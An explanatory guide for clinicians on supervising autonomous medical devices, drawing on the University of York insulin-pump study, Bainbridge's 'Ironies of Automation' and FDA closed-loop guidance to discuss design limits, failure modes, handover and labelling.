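# Supervising autonomous medical devices: what clinicians must know about how they fail and where their design limits lie

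## What it means to supervise an autonomous medical device

An autonomous medical device makes and carries out clinical decisions without a person approving each one. For example, some insulin pumps set their own rate from a glucose reading, and some computer systems read photographs of the eye and report whether a patient with diabetes needs to see a specialist. A clinician is still responsible for the patient, but now watches the device do a task the clinician once did, which requires different knowledge. A nurse in charge of an automated infusion pump has to know how to load the syringe and also recognize when the pump no longer suits the patient.

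The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*, practical guidance on AI in healthcare illustrated with an insulin pump for intensive care, treats clinicians as both users and supervisors of an autonomous system. Besides operating the device, they have to recognise the ways it can fail, behaviour that is wrong for the patient, and changes that may take the device outside the conditions its makers anticipated. Supervision is harder to set out in a manual than a task like loading a syringe, because it means comparing what the device is doing with what this particular patient needs.

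### The design envelope

The design envelope is the range of conditions for which the manufacturer designed and tested the device. It covers the patient, the equipment, the surroundings and how the device is used. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), gives a good idea of what belongs to each.

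Patient factors include the diseases, general health and other illnesses of the people the device is meant for. Two patients can respond differently to the same dose, and one patient's response can vary from day to day as the disease progresses or sensitivity to the drug changes. Age is also a factor, and Macquarie University's *How machine learning supports clinician decision making* gives the example of devices built on adult data, which are unsuitable for children.

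Equipment covers the sensor, the pump, the software and also the drug, since a new formulation may act differently in the body. The FDA warns that a monitor accurate enough for a clinician to read may not be accurate enough to steer treatment automatically. Surroundings means the place, whether an operating theatre, intensive care unit, ambulance or home, and anything there that interferes with the device. Electrical cutting tools, for instance, can disturb the brain-wave signal that guides some automated anaesthesia. Use means who operates the device, with what training, for which phase of treatment and under how much supervision.

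Knowledge of a device's design limits depends on testing, and the published testing is often thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. He could link 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The rest are not necessarily unsafe, and manufacturers may hold unpublished test results. But most of the studies Lunde found were observational, with small, homogeneous groups of patients, and they often left out vulnerable people. A hospital whose patients differ from those groups therefore has little evidence of how well a device will work for them.

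### Three ways for things to go wrong

A failure mode is a particular way in which a device or one of its parts can go wrong. For example, the pump's motor can stop, so that the drug no longer reaches the patient. If the device detects the fault, it stops automatic control, enters a fallback mode, and triggers an alarm for the supervisor.

Treatment can also be wrong for the patient while every part of the device works, which is called a deviation. The University of York guidance describes a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, who needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual. The pump has managed septic patients successfully before, but this time its software does not detect the need. No fault alarm sounds because there is no fault. Somebody has to know that sepsis calls for tighter control and notice that the pump is not providing it.

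Clinicians may also use a device on a patient or in a setting outside its design limits. For example, a ward might use a device on a child when the manufacturer tested it only in adults, or a pump meant for intensive care might travel with its patient in an ambulance. The device may then work exactly as designed, and its readings may look normal. Because the problem lies outside the device, the clinician is often better placed to notice it.

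Clinicians at the bedside can find it hard to tell a deviation from a departure from the envelope. The sepsis case is a deviation if the manufacturer designed and tested the pump for septic patients. Otherwise, the patient left the envelope when the infection developed. The supervisor should take over in both cases, but a deviation points to an algorithm that the manufacturer needs to correct, whereas a departure from the envelope means that the ward should not have left this patient on automatic control.

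### The closed loop

Many devices that treat the body automatically are closed-loop devices, which measure a body variable and adjust treatment to keep it at a target. In an automated insulin system, for example, a sensor measures blood sugar. A control algorithm, the set of rules in the software, compares the reading with the target and calculates a new insulin rate. An actuator, here the pump, delivers the insulin. The sensor then measures how the body responds, and the cycle repeats. Anything else that changes the variable, such as a meal or another drug, is a disturbance, and the algorithm has to correct for it even if it has no information about the cause.

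The patient is thus one link in the loop, and the one the manufacturer cannot specify. The other links have their own limits. The sensor often measures a stand-in for the variable that matters. The FDA gives the example of oxygen delivery for newborns, in which the device aims to control arterial oxygen saturation but relies on a pulse oximeter, a light sensor on the skin that can lose accuracy at low saturations. If the oximeter reads too high, the algorithm will keep the reading on target while the baby gets too little oxygen. The sensor and the body also respond with a delay, so one correction may still be taking effect when the next arrives. Finally, an actuator has a maximum and a minimum output, and a device that has reached either is in saturation, meaning it cannot correct any further in that direction.

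Clinicians seldom judge a patient by one number. The FDA asks manufacturers to identify where accepted care relies on a full assessment of the patient but the device uses a single measured variable. Treatment also has effects that the device does not measure. Anaesthetics lower blood pressure and opioid painkillers slow breathing, and a controller that measures only depth of anaesthesia or only pain will not correct for either effect. Knowing which variable the device measures helps a supervisor identify which others a person must watch.

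### From advice to action

A device can be automatic without being autonomous. *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions*, a 2022 review of surgical technology, compares two powered staplers for joining bowel. One fires when the surgeon activates it, without interpreting any data. The other first measures tissue thickness with a sensor and will not fire if the tissue is too thick or too thin.

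The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains a scale for software, *CPT Appendix S*, that helps determine the wording of US procedure codes. The AMA's coding panel accepted a revision to the scale in May 2026. The scale has three classes and divides the autonomous class into three levels.

| Class | What the software does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Presents relevant data without a score or a conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
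| Augmentative | Produces a new measure, such as a risk score | Uses the measure in reaching a decision |
| Autonomous, Level I | Recommends a diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Autonomous, Level II | Prepares an action and gives time to stop it | Stops the action if it is wrong |
| Autonomous, Level III | Starts the action and continues | Reviews performance and intervenes if needed |

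A supervisor most needs to know what happens if he or she does nothing. At Level I, the patient gets no treatment until somebody accepts the recommendation. At Levels II and III, treatment goes ahead anyway, so an inattentive supervisor has in effect approved it. Screening systems are harder to place on this scale. One that reports "no disease" starts no treatment, as at Level I, but the patient may go home without anyone having looked at the photograph.

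A scale of this kind describes how a device is designed, but people may use it differently. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that European device law uses the manufacturer's intended purpose to separate software that informs a decision from software that drives it, although the software's real influence depends on how people use it. If a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading it, software designed to advise functions much like a Level III device. A higher level is also not inherently better. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) argues that the right level depends on the clinical context, and that autonomy can vary within a single system.

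Automated insulin delivery is the clearest case of a device that now acts without someone approving each decision. In the opinion article *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes*, Maaz, Maaz and colleagues (2026) report that, under current standards of care, it is the preferred way to give insulin to people with type 1 diabetes who can use it safely. They propose that specialists focus on education, regular review and events such as pregnancy, other illness, repeated low blood sugar and technology failure. Most of these events are either failures or changes that could take the patient outside the conditions the device was designed for.

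Automated eye screening for diabetic disease is the other established case. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), "autonomous" here means that no physician reviews the images at the point of care. The result is used to decide who needs referral to a specialist and is not a final diagnosis. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (2025) reports that automated eye exams are among the most widely adopted uses of medical AI in the United States, but that even the most used medical AI devices reach fewer than 1% of the patients who could benefit. Breast screening may be next. Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that a European certification of September 2026 lets software from the company Vara issue reports on normal breast scans without direct review by a radiologist, though this is a trade-press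 article and therefore weaker evidence.

Most surgical robots are not autonomous devices. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) places 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots at the lowest of five levels of autonomy, where the surgeon controls every movement. It places 6% at the third level, where a robot can carry out a task such as suturing under supervision.

Counts of autonomous devices depend on how autonomy is defined and which devices are included. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) examined 104 machine-learning devices that the FDA had approved between May 2021 and April 2023. It classed 21% as making autonomous decisions and 52% as requiring a user to confirm the output. An earlier analysis with the same three classes, *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (2021), had put 14 of 49 devices, or 29%, in the autonomous-decision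 class, so these samples don't show a shift towards autonomy. That class includes software that moves a suspected stroke to the front of the queue of scans, even though a radiologist still reads the scan. Counts of machine-learning devices also leave out closed-loop devices that run on conventional rules or equations.

### Why watching is harder than it looks

The classic account of the supervisor's difficulty, *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, predates all of these devices. It discusses the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching for abnormal events and taking over when one occurs.

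Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An operator who has long watched an automatic controller may have become inexperienced again, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own handling. Knowledge fades in the same way, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice could replace it. Yet people take over mostly when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

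The supervisor also needs situational awareness, which in medicine means a current understanding of the state of the patient and the device. This takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A nurse called to the bedside by an alarm does not have that time, and must either act on little information or take time to check first.

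Nurses cannot be expected to watch a device continuously because, as Bainbridge argued, people cannot sustain that kind of attention. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated observers can keep effective visual attention for at most about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can monitor the device, but then somebody must notice when the alarm is broken. People also monitor a system less closely when it has worked acceptably for a long time. The FDA describes this complacency as less regular or less vigilant monitoring that comes from a lower suspicion of error.

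Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions without checking them. It differs from complacency, which might lead a nurse not to look at the pump for two hours. A nurse with automation bias looks at the pump and sees a dose that does not fit the patient, but assumes there must be a reason for it. More frequent checks would help with complacency but might not help with automation bias.

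Even an attentive supervisor has trouble judging a device that the hospital bought because it does the job better than people do. The software may weigh more data, and faster, than a person can follow, so the supervisor can only ask whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." She also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for each change until the trend is beyond control. A medical device can mask a patient's decline in this way. If it holds blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug while the patient bleeds, the pressure on the screen stays normal, and the warning sign is the rising dose.

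Bainbridge's argument about chemical plants may not fully carry over to hospitals. The York guidance cautions that clinical systems are not necessarily comparable with aircraft or autonomous vehicles. The vigilance finding probably transfers least well, since a nurse rarely watches a single display and is more likely to be busy with another patient. The points about lost practice and missing awareness depend much less on the setting. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to look for places where the ironies persisted. In medicine, *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* (2026) lists automation bias and loss of skills among the problems of clinical AI, and judges that clinician oversight alone is not enough for complex, high-volume output.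 That is a reviewer's judgement, not a measurement, but it is consistent with Bainbridge's reasoning.

Despite these problems, Bainbridge did not want people out of the control room. She thought they could be impressive problem solvers when they had enough time. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further in defending operators. It argues that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability to control, although training, procedures and automation would not work unless people adapted them to each case. Nurses adapt in this way when they see that a septic patient needs something other than what the pump is giving.

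## An autonomous insulin pump in intensive care: the York study

The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* is the summary page of the research project behind the guidance on the insulin pump and the septic patient. The project brought together safety consultants, NHS Digital and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital, and its final report came out in February 2022. The team wanted to find out what assurance patients, staff and regulators would need before a hospital let a pump set its own doses. They studied how an English intensive care unit worked at the time and reasoned about what could go wrong if an autonomous pump were used there. Nobody built or tested such a pump, so the results are predictions and design proposals, with no data on how nurses behave around the device.

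The team used three hazard-analysis methods. In the first, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, an analyst lists the mistakes a person could make at each step of a task. Analysts use the second, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to trace how ordinary variations in people's work combine to produce an unexpected result. The third was NHS Digital's SMART approach.

Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, found that nurses sometimes depart from written procedure by giving a drug before a doctor has prescribed it and getting the prescription afterwards. Whether they do this depends on how risky and urgent the drug is and whether a doctor is free. A pump that could not start without an electronic prescription would prevent this, so the imagined pump has a manual override, and the doctor gets reminders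 to complete the order.

For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 hospital staff, four patients, five technology developers and four regulators between May and November 2019. The intensive care unit had 16 beds and about 100 nurses, and cared for 1,300 patients a year. Each interview lasted 20 to 45 minutes and was about a scenario, since there was no device to try. The interviews are good evidence of what worries the people who run such a unit, but they can't show how often those problems would occur.

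### The imagined pump

The patient in the scenario is 68 and has type 2 diabetes and sepsis following pneumonia. Without automation, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, including the patient's identity, the prescription and the contents of the syringe, before starting the insulin. The nurse then reviews blood sugar results through the shift and adjusts the insulin rate, typically using a sliding scale, which is a table that gives a rate for each range of blood sugar.

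The imagined pump uses barcodes in place of manual checks, and if everything matches, the infusion starts without anyone confirming it. A sampling device in a central vein measures blood sugar continuously. The pump adjusts the infusion rate in response, and as it learns how much insulin the patient needs, it also adjusts the rate in advance, all within limits on the rate. Sujan and colleagues place this pump at level 5, the top of a scale they adapted from one for self-driving cars. They place the smart pumps of 2020 at level 2.

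The pump also selects its own rate limits after the barcode check. If the prescription is wrong, the limits could be wrong too and would then offer little protection.

### What the nurse has to notice

In one scenario, the pump calculates a 70% likelihood that the patient's response calls for a different sliding scale. It changes the scale and switches on an "uncertainty marker" to alert the nurse. If the 70% estimate is accurate, about three in ten such changes are mistaken. The marker comes on as the change happens, so the nurse is reviewing an action already under way. To judge it, the nurse needs to know whether the new scale gives more insulin or less, which the percentage alone does not show. A mistaken move to a stronger scale can cause low blood sugar, which is usually a more urgent danger than high blood sugar.

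The marker also competes with other signals. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that an intensive care professional can be exposed to more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. If the marker came on at every slightly doubtful decision, staff would soon ignore it, as they do some other alarms, so somebody has to choose a threshold for it.

A septic patient who needs tighter control is harder to notice, because no marker comes on. The team proposes that the pump display the reasons for its decisions and that the hospital train nurses in the ways it can behave inappropriately. But if the pump is aiming at the wrong target, each dose can be correct for that target, and a nurse who checks only the reasoning will find nothing wrong.

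The nurse therefore needs to know what blood sugar target the doctors want for this patient. The evidence on targets is unsettled. Leelarathna, English and colleagues (2013) noted in *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements* that trials of how far to lower blood sugar in critical illness had given conflicting results. A unit would have to record its chosen target where the nurse can compare it with the pump's.

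In the last of these scenarios, blood sugar does not respond enough to the insulin, and the pump predicts that it will lose control of it. The pump posts an alert on the electronic health record and sounds an alarm for the nurse to take over. The nurse can then review the reason for the alert, the dose history and the forecast. The nurse's task is easier here than with the septic patient if the prediction comes early enough and somebody answers the alarm.

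### Designing the handover

Sujan and colleagues divide the design of a handover into decisions about when to hand over, to whom, what to pass on and how. They favour a "graceful" handover, in which the timing takes account of what people can do as well as the state of the patient. An early warning gives the nurse time to prepare, but the problem may resolve without help, and staff who get too many such warnings learn to wait. A late warning is more often needed but leaves less time. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, a nurse who has been busy elsewhere needs time to catch up, so an alarm that sounds only when control has failed is probably too late.

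The bedside nurse is the obvious person to alert, but a doctor may have to authorise a dose outside the usual protocol. The alert could be a sound at the bedside, a text message to a doctor elsewhere or an entry in the electronic record. An entry requires the pump to be linked to the record, and Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, report that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have linked the two.

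University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation* sets out the project's procedures for hospitals, which start from two kinds of limit. The pump may cross a soft limit, but doing so signals that a handover is approaching. It must never cross a hard limit. The hospital also has to decide whether the pump should have the same authority as a clinician or less. For example, a unit might let the pump raise insulin to the highest rate a nurse could set without calling a doctor.

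The pump then needs a rule for what to do between requesting a handover and getting an answer, a period the guidance calls the transfer state. It could keep adjusting the dose, hold it steady, or go back to the last dose known to be safe. The best choice for insulin depends on whether blood sugar is rising or falling.

| What the pump does while it waits | Blood sugar high and rising | Blood sugar low and falling |
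|---|---|---|
| Keeps adjusting | Gives more insulin, up to the hard limit; harmful if the reading is falsely high | Cuts or stops the insulin, which is what the patient needs |
| Holds the current rate | Blood sugar probably keeps rising, but the dose is predictable | Insulin keeps running and blood sugar keeps falling |
| Returns to the last safe rate | Gives less insulin if the earlier rate was lower, so blood sugar rises faster | Gives more insulin if the earlier rate was higher, so blood sugar falls faster |

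The pump's handover rule should therefore depend on the patient's blood sugar. Holding the insulin rate is a reasonable compromise when blood sugar is high, but when it is low the pump should stop the insulin without waiting for anyone. The hospital must also limit how long the transfer state can last.

Once the nurse has control, the pump enters its fallback mode, which the guidance calls a "safe state". It can switch off completely or remain in "hot standby", in which it keeps calculating in the background, making it easier to hand control back to the pump. In standby, the screen must show clearly that the pump is no longer setting the dose. Otherwise the nurse may think it is still treating the patient.

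The hospital also needs criteria for returning control to the pump. A normal blood sugar reading is not enough, because the nurse's own treatment may have produced it while the original problem remains. Finally, the pump needs to log the clinical readings, surroundings and settings that influenced its behaviour. An incident investigator will want the full log, but a nurse taking over needs a summary they can take in within a minute or so.

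### Monitoring between handovers

The same guidance covers how staff monitor the pump when it has not called for help. Nurses can check it routinely or respond to alerts. Responding to alerts takes less time, but it misses problems that neither the pump nor another monitor can detect, such as the septic patient's. Routine checks can find these problems if they are frequent enough for the nurse to keep up with the patient's condition, but if they are too frequent, the pump saves no work.

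In the interviews that Sujan and colleagues report, one intensive care nurse doubted that an autonomous pump would save much work. The nurse explained that checking the pumps is part of assessing the patient, so automatic adjustment would free up only seconds. Sujan has since written that a nurse's pump check is also a way to find out how the patient is feeling. If the pump needs no adjusting, nurses have one less reason to go to the bedside and may not notice that the patient looks worse. Routine checks should therefore include the patient as well as the screen.

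The guidance also calls for monitoring trends. If blood sugar has stayed at 8 mmol per litre for three hours while the insulin rate has doubled, the pump is masking a change, perhaps a worsening infection, and is closer to its limit.

A unit must also decide whether the nurse needs a second opinion or a senior's permission before taking control of the pump. Such a rule may prevent unnecessary takeovers, but at night it can add a delay when delay is most dangerous for the patient. It would be safer to let the nurse take control first and consult afterwards.

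The pump can check itself, another part of the care system can check it independently, or the hospital can combine the two. Self-checking is weak if it relies on the sensor that also guides the dose, because a false reading then makes both the dose and the check wrong. A blood test on a separate analyser avoids this problem, but a nurse usually has to take the sample.

### One handover at night

The doses and times in this example are invented. At midnight, a doctor gives a verbal order for a steroid, which raises blood sugar, and the nurse gives it. The doctor has not yet entered the order in the electronic record, so the pump has no information about it. The unit has set a soft limit of 4 units of insulin an hour and a hard limit of 6.

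At 2:10 the rate passes 4 units. A message appears on the pump and in the record, with a forecast that the rate will reach the hard limit within half an hour. The patient's nurse is helping a colleague with an emergency at the next bed and does not see the message.

By 2:25 the patient's blood sugar is 16 and rising, and the rate is 5 units. The pump sounds its alarm, requests a takeover and holds the rate at 5. Three minutes later another nurse silences the alarm, assuming that the patient's own nurse has heard it, but nobody has taken over. The design has to treat silencing an alarm and accepting control as separate actions, and the alarm should return if nobody accepts control.

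At 2:35 the ten minutes allowed for the transfer run out. The pump continues at 5 units, because switching itself off would leave a patient with high blood sugar without insulin. A second alert goes to the nurse in charge and the duty doctor.

The patient's nurse returns at 2:41 and reads the short version of the log, which shows a steep rise in insulin since midnight with little effect. Before changing anything, the nurse looks at the patient, checks that the line is delivering and tests a blood sample on the unit's analyser. The result agrees with the pump's reading, which makes a sensor fault unlikely. The nurse remembers the steroid, takes control and agrees a new rate with the doctor, and the pump goes into standby.

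At 5:00 the steroid is in the record, two separate blood tests match the sensor reading, and blood sugar is falling steadily. These are the unit's criteria for returning control to the pump, so the nurse does so and tells the day nurse about the episode at the end of the shift.

Thirty-one minutes passed between the soft limit and the takeover. This delay probably did little harm because the patient's blood sugar was high. If blood sugar had been very low with insulin still running, the same delay could have injured the patient's brain, so handover to a human cannot be the main protection against low blood sugar.

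### Training and a specialist nurse

The nurse in this example has to know how to set an insulin rate by hand, although the pump normally does it. Staff in the interviews had seen colleagues lose skills after earlier systems arrived. An autonomous pump would take over dose calculations, blood sugar tests and rate changes, and a nurse must be able to do all three to step in.

The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* gives three training requirements for an autonomous insulin pump. Clinicians must keep their core clinical skills, learn enough about how the AI works to identify its limitations, and receive training that addresses over-reliance. The project's procedures also include simulations away from the ward and dry runs on the ward, which test the procedure as well as the nurse. For example, a dry run of the night-time handover might reveal that nobody can hear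 the alarm from the next bed.

It is uncertain whether training prevents over-reliance. Sujan and colleagues cite a study in which drivers, despite being taught the limits of an autonomous car, were spending most of their time on phones or reading within a week.

The York requirements also recommend introducing the system gradually, starting in low-risk areas. This limits the harm from early faults and helps staff build trust. But after months of seeing the pump work on stable patients, nurses still have little evidence of how it will perform on septic ones, and they may have stopped checking it closely.

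The project also recommended that healthcare providers consider new AI specialist roles. In intensive care, an AI specialist nurse could lead the dry runs, review handovers that went wrong and give colleagues a second opinion when a device behaves oddly. But a week has 168 hours, so keeping one on duty at all times would take at least four or five people. A unit with a single specialist would usually have to manage night-time handovers without them, so the role is better suited to preparing other nurses to supervise than to replacing them as supervisors.

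### Can the pump recognise its own limits?

The handover design assumes that the pump can detect when it is nearing the limit of what it can manage. It does so in one scenario, but in another it fails to identify what a septic patient needs. The difference is that the sensor data show when a signal is missing or blood sugar stays high despite more insulin, but not when the target is wrong or the patient looks very ill.

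The pump needs a rule for when to call for help, even when a problem is visible. In the interviews, a member of the hospital's education staff described a case in which the insulin is already at 4, the top of the planned range, and blood sugar is still 25 after 15 minutes. The pump could go up to 6, then 8, then 12, and the interviewee asked at what point it would report a problem. Insulin takes time to work, so a call after 15 minutes may be premature, but each further increase adds to the risk that blood sugar will later fall too low.

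In the closed-loop trial by Leelarathna and colleagues, in a Cambridge neurosciences critical care unit, the unit's paper chart had a top rate of 6 units of insulin an hour and required the nurse to inform a doctor whenever blood sugar was above 10 mmol/L. The automatic controller had a cap of 50 units an hour, more than eight times the chart's top rate. A cap that high protects against a runaway dose, but a patient could be in danger long before the device reached it.

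The Cambridge device relied on outside checks for much of its protection. It prompted staff to do a separate blood test every one to six hours, more often when the sensor and the previous test disagreed, and every half hour when the sensor reading fell below 3.5. When the sensor was unavailable, staff entered blood results by hand every hour. Clinicians still had to supply about nine or ten measurements on the first day and seven on the second.

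Twelve patients had the device for up to 48 hours and twelve had the usual chart. Blood sugar was in the target range of 6 to 8 for 54% of the time with the device and 19% with the chart, and no patient in either group had low blood sugar. The chart aimed for a somewhat higher range, which exaggerates the difference. The controller coped with interruptions to feeding, typically two a day, although it received no information about feeding. This partly answers the interviewee's fear that a pump would have to account for every drug and feed.

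The trial is weaker evidence about supervision. It enrolled few patients and excluded people with fatal organ failure, severe clotting problems and several other conditions. A separate research nurse handled all study activities, so the device never depended on a busy ward nurse noticing a request. The device also measured sugar under the skin, whereas the York pump would sample blood from a vein. Leelarathna and colleagues warn that dextrose (a sugar solution) or other drugs can contaminate measurements taken from a vein. A falsely high reading would lead the York pump to give too much insulin, and its forecast would be based on the same error.

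Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 York-funded projects, including SAM, and still listed handover and the move to a supervisory role as challenges. They plan a framework for assuring the safety of the whole system of people and technology. One of the projects, on self-driving cars, developed software to predict how quickly a driver busy with something else would take over. The York pump has no such information about its nurse, who may be a step away or handling an emergency.

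Recognising a limit would solve only part of the problem. *2.6.2 Defining safe system response to changes*, from the same York centre, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, says that handing control to an operator is the safest response to some changes but unsafe for others. Its practical guidance on telling them apart is "to be determined". Nurses expect to be held responsible for the result. One asked the interviewers what would happen if a patient died because a drug had stopped running: "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?"

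## What US and EU rules say the supervisor must be told, shown and taught

The most detailed US source on what manufacturers must tell users of closed-loop devices is the FDA's September 2023 guidance. It covers machines that adjust anaesthetic, oxygen, ventilation, blood pressure drugs, insulin or body temperature in response to measurements of the patient.

The guidance is not binding. "Should" means a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law, but it has to convince the FDA's reviewers that the approach is adequate. The binding rules are more general. They require manufacturers to document how they design a device and control its risks, and since February 2026 they have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in device companies.

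Manufacturers helped shape the FDA's guidance on physiologic closed-loop control (PCLC) devices. The draft drew 17 published comments from device companies, a hospital and a research organisation (Eglovitch, 2022, *Device companies urge FDA to refine guidance on PCLC devices*). Becton Dickinson wanted the guidance to cover heating and cooling systems. GE Healthcare asked the FDA to add slow drift in sensor calibration to its list of risks, and Medtronic asked it to add sensor failure. The final version includes all three (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*).

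### Hazards from the patient, the device and its use

The FDA asks manufacturers to work out how much patients' responses to the same treatment vary, both in normal conditions and in the worst conditions a clinician could reasonably encounter. It also asks them to consider disturbances, which can include a second closed-loop device on the same patient. For example, if one device controls depth of anaesthesia and another controls blood pressure, more anaesthetic lowers the pressure and the second device gives more of its own drug in response, so both doses can rise while both readings stay on target.

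Device hazards include noisy signals, delays, lost communication between parts, cyberattacks and a pump that delivers a different dose from the one the algorithm set. Some hazards are harder to foresee, such as a controller that adjusts the dose every few minutes using a table that researchers tested with hourly adjustments. If the drug acts slowly, the controller could increase the dose several times before the first increase has taken full effect. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to examine any difference between how a study applied the dosing rules and how the device applies them.

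Use hazards arise because the clinician now interacts less with both the patient and the device. The FDA lists complacency, automation bias, loss of situational awareness and loss of skill. It acknowledges that users' behaviour is hard to predict and that some errors appear only in realistic use. A manufacturer that runs a clinical study should therefore record what users do when a fault occurs and the device enters a fallback mode.

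### The standard behind the guidance

The FDA guidance itself mostly lists topics to consider. Much of the technical detail is in IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop controllers that supplements the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. The FDA cites specific clauses of the 2020 edition on instructions for use, alarms, data logging, fallback modes and the analysis of disturbances. Manufacturers can follow the standard or use an equivalent method.

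The standard also gives manufacturers common terms for a controller's performance. Settling time is how long the controlled variable takes to become steady after a change, overshoot is how far it goes past the target, and steady-state deviation is the gap from the target that remains once it is steady. A clinician who knows that an oxygen controller normally reaches its target within ten minutes can tell that a patient still below target after half an hour needs attention, even if no alarm has sounded.

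### What the label should contain

In device regulation, the label includes the instructions for use as well as the sticker on the machine. The FDA recommends that the label describe the conditions in which the manufacturer validated the device, including the patients, disturbances, settings and duration of use. If the longest test lasted 12 hours, a patient on a third day of automatic control is outside the device's design limits, even though nothing visible has changed.

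Sensor position can matter in the same way. A stand-alone monitor may have sensors for several parts of the body, but the manufacturer may have validated the closed-loop device with a sensor in only one place. A nurse who moves an oxygen probe from a cold finger to an ear may get a better signal but use the device in a way that wasn't tested. The label should specify where the sensor can go and which sensor models and software versions work with the device.

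The FDA also wants the label to give users a mental model, meaning a description of how the device works that lets them recognise when it is reaching its limits and know what to do. For an oxygen controller, the label might state that the device raises oxygen when the reading is below target, waits a few minutes between changes, cannot go above a fixed maximum, and does not measure carbon dioxide. From the last point, a nurse can work out that a patient who is breathing too little may have a normal oxygen reading while carbon dioxide builds up. Neither the source code nor a statement that the device uses "advanced control" would help the nurse see this.

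The label should also state what the device does not do for the patient and what the user remains responsible for. Other recommended items include the meaning of each alarm, the checks to make before use, and a procedure for checking every mode after a software update. A long manual can contain all of this and still be of little use in the middle of the night, so the most urgent parts have to be on the screen and in the training.

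### What the screen should show

The screen should show which mode the device is in and, if the mode has changed, why. The FDA is concerned about mode confusion, in which a user is mistaken about what the device is doing, as could happen with the York pump in standby.

The FDA uses the terms "entrance criteria" and "exit criteria" for information that passes between the user and the device, not for thresholds that switch an automatic mode on or off. Entrance criteria are the information about the patient, the equipment and the surroundings that the device needs before an automatic mode starts. Some of it comes from the user and some from the device or other equipment. If a nurse enters the wrong body weight, for instance, the device may calculate every later dose from it. Exit criteria are the information the device gives the user when an automatic mode is ending, so that the user can manage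 the patient safely.

In the FDA's example of a fallback mode, a drug pump's sensor becomes disconnected, and the pump notifies the user and switches to open-loop delivery, giving the drug at a preset rate without feedback from the patient. The screen should then show how much drug the patient received in automatic mode, the history of the vital signs, the reason for the switch and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the pump should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise it could exceed a limit on the total dose or give more drug before a manual injection has taken effect.

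A fallback mode must not get in the way of a user who wants to take over. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time, access to the controls and training, so a design that is safe only if the user responds within 30 seconds may be unsuitable for a nurse caring for two patients.

Saturation needs its own warning. The FDA gives the example of a device that has delivered treatment at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. The maximum may be a physical limit, such as the pump's top speed, or a software limit on the rate, the total dose or the speed of change. A clinician with the right authority may be able to exceed a software limit by taking manual control, but not a physical one. A device can also saturate at its minimum. If a patient's blood sugar is still falling after an insulin pump has stopped, the pump can do nothing more to help.

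### How automatic oxygen can hide a decline

In medicine, oxygen saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. In this invented example, a patient with pneumonia is on an oxygen controller with a target saturation of 94%, and the monitor's low-oxygen alarm is set at 90%.

| Time | Oxygen in the inspired gas | Oxygen saturation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | 30% | 94% | 313 |
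| 22:00 | 40% | 94% | 235 |
| 00:00 | 55% | 94% | 171 |
| 02:00 | 70% | 94% | 134 |

The ratio is the oxygen saturation divided by the fraction of inspired oxygen, so the first row is 94 ÷ 0.30. It is a rough measure of how well the lungs are passing oxygen into the blood. Over six hours it falls by more than half, while the saturation, which is the number most people look at, does not change. The fall shows that somebody should examine the patient, though it does not identify the cause, which could be worsening pneumonia, a collapsed lung or a plug of mucus.

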